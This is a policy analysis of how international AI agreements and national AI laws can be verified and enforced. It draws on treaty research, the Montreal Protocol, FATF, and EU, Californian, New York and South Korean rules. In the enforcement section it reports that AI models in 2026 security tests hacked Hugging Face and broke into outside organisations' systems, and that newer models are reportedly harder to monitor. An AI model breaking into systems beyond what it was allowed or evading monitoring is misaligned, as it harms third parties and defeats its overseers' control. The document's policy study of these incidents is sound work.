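Nuclear weapons fit the theory poorly. In 1987 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles, and both destroyed them. This was a deep promise with no penalty clause. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was about to disappear, so nobody can tell how deep the promise was. They may be right, but the same reply could explain away almost any deep treaty that worked without penalties. The US later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, failed to get it withdrawn, and left the treaty in 2019.

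Each theory fits some AI commitments. The Australian officials who were unsure how to treat the Medicare breach needed training and a better procedure, and a penalty would not have taught them what to do. A government that secretly let a developer exceed an agreed limit on AI training would be breaking its commitment deliberately.

### The evidence from 224 studies

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of quantitative research on whether treaties work. Their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had set out the comparisons they planned to make by field and by enforcement mechanism, which made it harder to pick out striking results afterwards. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant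 studies, 82 of which gave enough detail to pool. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour, while joining the GATT, a trade agreement, was associated with less.

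In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman find that enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design feature studied that was associated with better results outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

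That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. To combine studies of child labour with studies of pollution, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty that cut pollution by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 points, would score 4, while one that cut it by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, would score only 2. The pooled figures are therefore a better measure of how clearly researchers could detect an effect than of its size, and a treaty with few good studies can look ineffective.

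The finding on enforcement has the same weakness as the evidence on torture reports, because governments that intend to keep a promise may be more willing to accept a penalty clause. Simmons points out that states do not ratify treaties at random, and statistical corrections for this are highly imperfect. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because a country that loses sales can raise its own tariffs in response.

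The review also found larger effects when researchers measured them soon after signature, and when fewer countries negotiated the treaty (Poirier mentions fewer than five or so). The smaller-group finding is mildly encouraging for an agreement among the few states with frontier developers, but the review excluded bilateral treaties, so it offers no direct evidence about a deal between the United States and China.

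The synthesis gives reason to doubt that publicity alone will make states keep costly promises. It does not show which penalties work or how heavy they need to be. A closer look at two systems with real consequences is more helpful for answering those questions.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combines help and penalties about as well as any treaty has. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, at first mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in fridges, aerosols and foam. It originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

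From 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as fridges. A country outside the treaty could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the same limits as the parties.

When few countries had joined, staying out could be profitable because a factory outside the treaty could supply customers that members no longer served. Each country that joined left outsiders with one fewer supplier and one fewer market, until they had hardly anyone left to trade with. The trade restrictions therefore worked mainly as a threat, which became stronger as more countries joined.

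Poorer countries objected that rich ones had caused nearly all the damage to the ozone layer and now wanted to sell them substitutes for the chemicals responsible. The Montreal Protocol already gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also agreed to create a fund that pays the additional cost of switching, such as the cost of refitting a fridge factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion.

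When a country falls behind on its commitments under the Montreal Protocol, the procedure starts with help. Another party, the secretariat or the country itself can bring the case to a committee of ten parties, and the full meeting of the parties then decides on a response. It can offer assistance, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop making CFCs by the deadline of January 1996. The other parties restricted where it could sell them and tied aid to a plan with set dates. Donors helped pay to close the factories, and Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, five years late.

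Downs and colleagues considered the Montreal Protocol shallow. They cited economists who thought it mostly formalised cuts that companies were already willing to make, and noted that most of the reductions came before ratification. That judgement fits the early years better than the later ones. The parties later replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out, using a procedure for tightening the limits, and every UN member eventually joined. Scott Barrett, one of the economists Downs and colleagues cited, later gave the trade restrictions much of the credit.

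The parties also had a way to catch breaches that no government reported. By 2010 countries were declaring almost no new production of CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found from air samples that global emissions had risen since 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell. Scientists found this breach without entering Chinese factories, but a secret AI training run leaves no comparable evidence in the air over a neighbouring country.

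### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, is not based on a treaty. Its 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing are soft law, like the Basel banking standards, but the FATF puts more pressure on countries that ignore them than the Basel Committee does. Foreign experts assess what a country's laws require and, separately, how well those laws work in practice.

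FATF then publishes two lists of countries with serious failings. A country on the grey list has promised to fix its failings by agreed dates and accepts closer monitoring in the meantime, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). FATF asks governments to make their banks apply extra checks to dealings with countries on the blacklist. It has also asked governments to restrict financial dealings with Iran and North Korea.

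*FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) describes how FATF also used warnings and the possibility of expulsion to press two of its own members, Austria and Turkey. Austria gave up its anonymous savings accounts in 2000 after FATF threatened to suspend its membership.

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that FATF's listing of countries significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. Morse argues that international banks treat a listing as a warning and move money out of the country, and the government then legislates to get the money back. If so, a listing has most of the effect of a sanction without any government having to impose one.

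Case-Ruchala and Nance doubt that explanation. They found no significant link between listing and foreign bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks already have to consult many other lists and can buy detailed profiles of individual clients, so a country's listing may tell them little new. Payment records give the explanation slight support, since grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments.

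Governments could still be legislating because they fear a loss of business that is small or never comes. Listing would then work only while they believed in the danger, and that belief is a less reliable basis for AI rules than a real loss.

New laws have not always changed what banks do. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, notes that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet in field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers properly, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

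Pressure can also fail when a government cannot get the rest of its political system to agree. Responsible Statecraft (2020) reported that Iran's government got four bills through parliament to satisfy FATF, but only two became law, and FATF called for countermeasures again in February 2020.

### What inspectors could check

Penalising a breach of an AI treaty requires detecting it first. The hard part is establishing what a country's developers or army are doing with their chips.

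*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that what a state declares about its large data centres and models is true, and finding out whether it has left anything out. A determined cheat would probably find the second check harder to defeat completely, because hiding thousands of chips involves many suppliers and employees, but this check also depends more on good intelligence.

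States could start using some detection methods almost at once. They could protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, if the host country agreed, inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Electricity use can reveal a large computing facility, though it does not by itself show whether the facility is training AI or running a climate simulation.

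Methods for confirming what the chips have computed without exposing a company's models and data need much more development. Engineers would have to build secure features into the chips or attach monitoring devices that both sides trust, then let hostile experts try to break them. Testing a model is similarly difficult because inspectors must be sure they are testing the one the developer actually uses.

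*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chips that meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Work that began now would therefore finish between about 2032 and 2034.

Several imperfect checks can catch more violations than one. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence are not independent, because they all depend on someone inside being willing to talk. A project with a small, loyal staff could evade all three, so the chance of a miss would be higher than one in eight. This is the main argument for investing in technical checks, even though methods that rely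 on people are easier to deploy.

Existing methods could probably support a treaty that requires states to declare their largest data centres and admit inspectors, but not yet a strict limit on training between rivals who each expect the other to cheat. Baker and colleagues caution that even with perfect verification, governments would have to show that the limit made people safer.

### Market access, chips and help

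As a penalty modelled on the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, a group of countries could admit AI services only from states with an adequate frontier AI law. Developers would then have a reason to lobby their own governments for legislation. The penalty would be stronger as more countries joined the group.

The comparison with fridges is limited, however, partly because customs officers cannot stop people downloading an open-weight model the way they can stop a fridge at the border. A country that shut out a leading model would also deprive its own hospitals and companies of it, whereas buyers of fridges soon had good substitutes. Excluding services because of where they come from could also break WTO rules, unless the group could rely on an exception such as the one for security.

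The EU already applies its AI Act directly to foreign developers that sell there, so it does not need their governments to act first. Pressure on a government helps most with AI that a law on sales does not cover, especially models that a developer or an army uses only internally.

Advanced chips are better suited to trade restrictions because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. The US has restricted their export to China since October 2022. But export controls do not by themselves reveal who ends up using a chip, or whether a buyer in a third country has passed it on, and Ansari finds that nobody can yet check this reliably. A long restriction also encourages the restricted country to build its own chip industry, after which threatening to withhold chips is no longer effective.

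Another weakness of chip controls as a penalty for breaking AI commitments is that one government can trade them away. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A treaty penalty would be more credible if the treaty stated the conditions for imposing and lifting it, and if several exporting countries had to agree on any change.

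A milder version could borrow from FATF. Assessors would rate each state's frontier AI law on paper and in practice, and publish a list of states that fell short. Cloud companies and chip sellers would then have to make extra checks on large customers from listed countries, as banks do with customers from countries on FATF's lists. Ansari considers identity checks for cloud customers feasible in the near term, although a customer could split its work among several providers. Honest companies in a listed country would bear part of the expense, so a state should be able to get off the list quickly once it had fixed the shortcomings.

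Help with research and evaluation suits states that want to comply but cannot. An AI fund could pay for testing staff, secure computers and incident teams in countries that use frontier models but have no institute able to examine them. Environmental treaties that offer assistance have attracted more members, and an AI treaty that offered it might too. Richer states could receive other benefits, such as early access to other countries' test results and joint safety research, which they would lose if they broke the rules.

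Exclusion from joint research would be a light penalty for a country with its own leading laboratories. It could also backfire, because everyone gains if a careless developer learns about a dangerous flaw. Governments should probably keep sharing urgent safety information even with a state they are punishing, and withhold only benefits such as funding and computing time.

### When the state under pressure leads in AI

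Most of these measures, such as a chip ban, work poorly against the United States, which needs little from other countries. China is more vulnerable to them, but it has a large domestic market and its developers are close behind the American ones. Penalties that worked only against the remaining countries would miss the two whose compliance matters most.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has had trouble holding the US to its standards. In 2016 its evaluators rated the country non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership, but FATF did not put it on the grey list of countries under increased monitoring. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring many companies to report their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies.

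A trade dispute gives a more encouraging example. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against them the following year. The EU prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of goods, including products from politically important US states, and Bush withdrew the tariffs in December 2003. The EU had a market of similar size, a ruling in its favour, and a penalty aimed at people whose votes the president needed.

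That would be difficult to repeat now. Since 2019 the US has disabled the WTO's appeals body by blocking appointments to it, so a government that loses a case can often stall it by appealing. In August 2025 Trump threatened higher tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital rules discriminate against American technology companies. The US is therefore already using chip exports, the strongest source of leverage in AI, against governments that might want to regulate its companies.

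Some other countries do have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms supply essential materials. The Dutch and Japanese governments signed the Paris Declaration in November. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and the Netherlands and Japan rely on the US for their defence, so neither is likely to withhold supplies over an AI safety breach. They could more plausibly use their position in negotiations, for example by asking the US to participate in inspections as part of a wider deal on export controls.

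If the US or China breaks an agreement between them, the realistic penalty is that the other stops complying too, as in the payoff example. International law already allows this, since a serious breach of a treaty between two states entitles the other to suspend it. This penalty requires no court and no help from other countries, but it works only if each government values the other's restraint and would discover a breach before the other side had gained much from it. Early discovery depends on verification, so it matters a great deal that verification is still immature.

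A threat to suspend the whole agreement is also too large for a small breach. If China reported an incident two weeks late, the US would hardly give up inspections over it, and both sides would learn that late reports have no consequences. The two governments could instead agree on a scale of responses in advance. A late report might entitle the other side to an explanation within days, and a second late report might entitle it to an extra inspection. If a government refused the inspection, the other could suspend one limit on its own training until the inspectors were let in.

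## Enforcing national law against AI developers

Governments have to enforce AI laws against companies that know far more about their models than officials do. The first serious test of this enforcement came in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in a security test had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

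To act on the Hugging Face breach, the Commission's AI Office needs authority over OpenAI, an American company, and over models that OpenAI was still testing. It needs the company's records of what happened and engineers who can understand them. It has to identify a precise duty that OpenAI broke. Any fine has to be large enough to matter to the company, and the office needs the power to stop the release of a model that is too dangerous to sell.

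In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's frontier AI law, by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Because developers write the frameworks that SB 53 makes them follow, they can benefit from their own unclear drafting. A legislature could tell courts to interpret ambiguities against the developer, as courts often do against insurers when a policy is unclear.

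### Powers, fines and staff

| | EU | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | AI Office, for the Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | Science ministry |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
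| Power to examine a model | Yes, including source code | None in the act | None in the act | Can demand records and inspect premises |
| Power to stop a model | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it | None in the act | None in the act | Can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
| Staff | Over 140, including over 40 on AI safety; 38 more announced | No separate figure published | No separate figure published | About 30 planned at a supporting safety institute |
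| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Information requests | No known case | Law not yet in force | No known fine |

The EU has the strongest enforcement powers over AI developers. Its AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). On 20 July, the Commission adopted detailed procedures for these evaluations, including access through a model's programming interface (Sorainen's *European Legal Update*, 2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release.

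California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a framework, breaks it, lies about catastrophic risk or hides a reportable incident. New York's act is similar. Its legislature originally set the fines at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million in a deal with the governor.

South Korea's ministry can order a company to stop a violation, which is a stronger power than either American state has. But a company that breaches the frontier safety duties is fined only if it ignores such an order. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year on fines, so developers could not expect any before 2027.

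**Staffing** is harder to compare. Before the EU's new powers began, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor companies, as McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported. If all of them joined the safety unit, it would have roughly 80. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

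The office can also call on a European Commission panel of 60 independent experts. They can help interpret a test, but they serve part-time and can't replace inspectors who follow one company's models from month to month.

### What the maximum fine would cost

OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025. On that revenue, the largest possible EU fine would be:

3% × $13 billion = $390 million

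A fine imposed in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue and could be much larger. The alternative figure of €15 million matters only for companies with revenue below €500 million, since 3% of €500 million is €15 million.

At the same revenue, OpenAI would need about 40 minutes to earn enough to pay California's maximum penalty for one violation, and less than a minute for South Korea's. A California court might find several violations, but it would have to find 390 for the total to match the EU's maximum.

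A company also considers how likely it is to pay. Suppose that it could gain $100 million by skipping a required safety step and releasing a model early. A fine deters it, if money is all it cares about, only when:

chance of the fine > gain from the breach ÷ size of the fine

At the EU's maximum fine, the chance of punishment would have to be about 26% ($100 million ÷ $390 million) to deter a violation. California's fine for a single violation would not be enough even if punishment were certain. Bad publicity adds to the deterrent in both places, but its effect is hard to quantify.

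Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, and the largest so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1% of the company's turnover. The power to withdraw a model may therefore deter a large developer more than fines do, because the developer could lose all its European sales of that model.

The frontier AI bill from Senators Warner and Schatz would impose penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million. Daily penalties suit a duty that a company can start meeting at any time, such as filing a missing report, but work less well for a dangerous release that is completed within a day.

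### The EU's first enforcement steps

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate or fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The effect was visible by March 2026, when an AI Office official complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026).

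The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU. Some reports place the requests in September because the Commission announced on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received them (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The companies are in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

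Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an official speech in Dublin on 14 October, without naming the companies. "Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules," Virkkunen said (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Probably fewer than 30 developers had to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions went to only some developers of the most advanced models, and the article's figure of more than 30 is for developers asked about copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The safety questions covered protection against theft of a model by people or by AI, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of models after release.

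If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply. A company could still give a complete answer that nobody outside the company can check. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Pour Demain and others point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and evaluation results.

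Officials began to speak more sharply in September, when a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the panel of experts held a special meeting on models that had escaped control, according to the European Commission. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin.

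In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic or fined either company. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

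The Commission has gone further under the older Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X after sexually explicit manipulated images made with the Grok AI tool appeared there (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

### Models inside the company

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model that a developer is still testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) focuses on this question. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act does not apply to the two incidents because of Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

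The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in "real world conditions", but that phrase was written for planned trials outside a laboratory and does not fit an accidental escape well.

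Both readings are plausible. The Commission's reading is stronger if the company later sold the same model in the EU, because the duty to assess it would then clearly apply and the escape would be evidence of what the company missed. It is weakest for a model that the company only ever uses internally. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports Virkkunen's view that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents. An amendment that expressly covered internal use would support that view better than a contested reading of Article 55 does.

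Judging by the headline of an earlier Euractiv report, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. The notification makes it slightly harder for the company to argue that the Act is irrelevant to the incident, though companies often notify regulators as a precaution.

California's law expressly covers internal use, but it defines reportable incidents narrowly. Officials everywhere also have trouble finding out that an internal model exists. Requiring developers to register each training run above a compute threshold before it starts would give officials a list to work from.

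### Open-weight models

A regulator can order a company to stop offering an open-weight model, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority restricted the service of the Chinese developer DeepSeek because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about personal data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights and run the model on suitable hardware.

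The European Commission (2024) explained in a consultation paper that the AI Act exempts developers of open-weight models from some documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The exemption therefore does not cover the strongest open models. Their developers' most important duties need to apply before release, when a regulator can still require a fix.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations of further training. Someone could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount and so avoid a provider's duties under this rule. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to whatever they did with the modified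 model.

### Developers abroad

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as *EU begins enforcing AI Act, expanding oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* explains. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. South Korea also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local agent. Officials can send questions to these representatives, but the representatives rarely have enough assets to pay a large fine.

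Fines against foreign AI developers can be hard to enforce. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, roughly €90 million in total for collecting photos of people's faces from the internet. Clearview has no office in the EU, insists that EU law does not apply to it, and has reportedly not paid. American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments.

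OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are far more exposed to European enforcement than Clearview because they have European offices and customers. Enforcement is difficult against a developer that has neither and publishes its weights online. European officials could forbid European companies to use the files and press hosting platforms to remove them, but a determined user could get them elsewhere.

### Government use

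South Korea's law, like the AI Act, exempts AI used only for defence or national security. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the US federal government. Even without this exception, a state could not regulate the federal government's own use of AI.

Governments can also push developers towards weaker safeguards. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials who want fewer restrictions on a model are unlikely to be its best regulators. A parliament could empower an independent inspector with security clearance to examine military models and report in secret to a committee. This would be a much weaker check than a public fine, but it would allow someone outside the ministry to object.

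### Consumer law and broken promises

Regulators can sometimes enforce a voluntary promise without any AI law. In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning it could affect what they buy or do.

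The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The order made Facebook's privacy promises binding, but the penalty came seven years later.

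How well the method works against AI developers depends heavily on what the company promised. "We take safety seriously" is too vague for a court to call false, but releasing an untested model would disprove the claim that "an independent laboratory tests every model before release". The White House Accord's promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 is almost as clear, although the FTC would still need to show that customers cared about it. A company that broke the promise because its plans changed could argue that it made the promise honestly.

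State attorneys general have similar powers and can use them without federal approval. California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson under that law and a related one for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Each of a very large number of communications counted as a separate violation. A developer that deceived many customers about safety could therefore pay much more under California's general consumer law than under its frontier AI law.

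On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under the same Unfair Competition Law. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies partly on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

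The nonprofits must first show that they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Fear of a future catastrophe is not enough. But California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by spending staff time and money responding to a threat to its mission, as long as it did not do so merely to bring a lawsuit. Public Citizen could perhaps point to staff time it diverted to frontier AI.

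The plaintiffs must then prove that the companies' conduct is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. An unlawful practice breaks some other law, so they would have to identify one. A fraudulent practice is likely to deceive the public, which is awkward to argue from executives' warnings because the warnings disclose the danger. California courts have used several tests for unfairness. One weighs the harm to the victims against the usefulness of the conduct, and another requires the conduct to violate a policy already found in a specific law.

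The warnings are evidence that executives knew of serious risks, but they do not establish how likely a catastrophe is or which company's next model would cause it. The companies can point to AI's medical and scientific benefits, and to the legislature's choice in SB 53 to allow frontier development subject to published safeguards. California judges may also decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex policy questions that belong with a legislature or agency.

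A court seems unlikely to order a halt to all frontier AI development. A narrower claim, such as that one company sold a model as independently tested when it was not, would have a better chance. Even an unsuccessful suit could matter if it reached discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents.

### Liability after harm

People harmed by an AI system can sue for damages. In an American negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. A developer's published safety framework helps show what it considered reasonable. In a product liability case, the victim generally must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, and the parties agreed to settle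 in January 2026.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. National laws must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove that the developer was careless, and a court may presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, property damage and lost personal data. A business like Hugging Face would have to rely on other laws.

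The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault and causation easier to prove in those other cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament questioned Virkkunen at length about the withdrawal (Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism*).

Liability works best for harms that are common enough for their cost to be estimated and small enough for the developer to pay. A developer worth $500 billion can lose at most that amount, even if its model does $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it as if the harm were only a tenth as large. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, but no insurer could pay for the largest ones, and victims of an extinction-level event could not sue.

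### Employees who report violations

Employees are often the first people outside management to know that a company has skipped a test. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or managers about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The main protection against punishment covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same problem might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but is less suited to reports of dangers that involve no lawbreaking.

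The AI Office has its own confidential reporting tool for employees, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act against retaliation. This protection should help an employee in Europe more than one in San Francisco, whose employer is mostly subject to American employment law.

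Whistleblowers are particularly valuable for overseeing internal models, because a regulator may have no other way to learn what to ask for. They also save staff time. A regulator with 40 safety staff can't watch every training run, but it can investigate a well-documented tip.

### Whether strict enforcement drives developers away

Developers sometimes threaten to leave markets with strict rules, and occasionally they withhold products. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its first models that could process both images and text, citing unpredictable regulation. If a leading developer delays its models in Europe, start-ups there may move abroad. Europe also depends heavily on American technology companies, so losing access to their products is a greater threat there than it would be in the US.

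Regulators reply that access to a large market gives them leverage. When Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service for Italian users. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the future AI Act, but he retracted the statement within days.

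The size of the fine gives some idea of when leaving would pay:

maximum fine ÷ annual EU revenue = 3% ÷ EU share of worldwide revenue

For a developer that earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, the largest fine would equal 15% of one year's European sales. It would exceed a year's European sales only if the EU share of revenue were below 3%. The fine alone should therefore rarely drive a company with substantial European business out of the EU, especially if the company could avoid the fine by complying.

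Compliance costs could still drive a company out of Europe, but it has cheaper options than leaving. It can release a model there several months late or offer a version with fewer features. Meta's case supports the sceptics on this point. In Italy, OpenAI made modest changes that were possible within weeks, so that case is weak evidence that a developer would accept an expensive safety test or abandon a model.

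European regulators also have less leverage the closer their rules get to the most dangerous activity. A developer that uses a model only for its own research earns no European revenue from that model, and may fear losing sales of its other products only if the regulator can link those sales to the research. Congress could authorize a federal agency to stop such research but has not. California could regulate it more strictly, though companies could move some work to other states.

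Europe also risks US retaliation. McNeil notes that large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump, who had already threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules. The Commission could reduce that risk by starting with a case that involves a clear duty and a modest remedy, such as an order to improve containment before the next test. If it starts with a maximum fine based on a disputed reading of the research exemption, it may face both a trade dispute and a defeat in court.

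## Revising binding rules, and leaving them

A regulator can enforce a precise duty much more easily than a vague one, but a precise rule about frontier AI goes out of date sooner. A statutory duty to "manage severe risks responsibly" could stay in force for decades without needing an update, but it is so vague that a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. A court can easily apply a duty to report every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but that threshold gradually becomes less useful for identifying the most dangerous models.

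### How fast a compute threshold ages

Assume that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year. After *t* years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations needs 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ. The figure reaches 10²⁴ when 3ᵗ = 100:

t = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

A developer could then build an equally capable model with 1% of the computation and owe no report.

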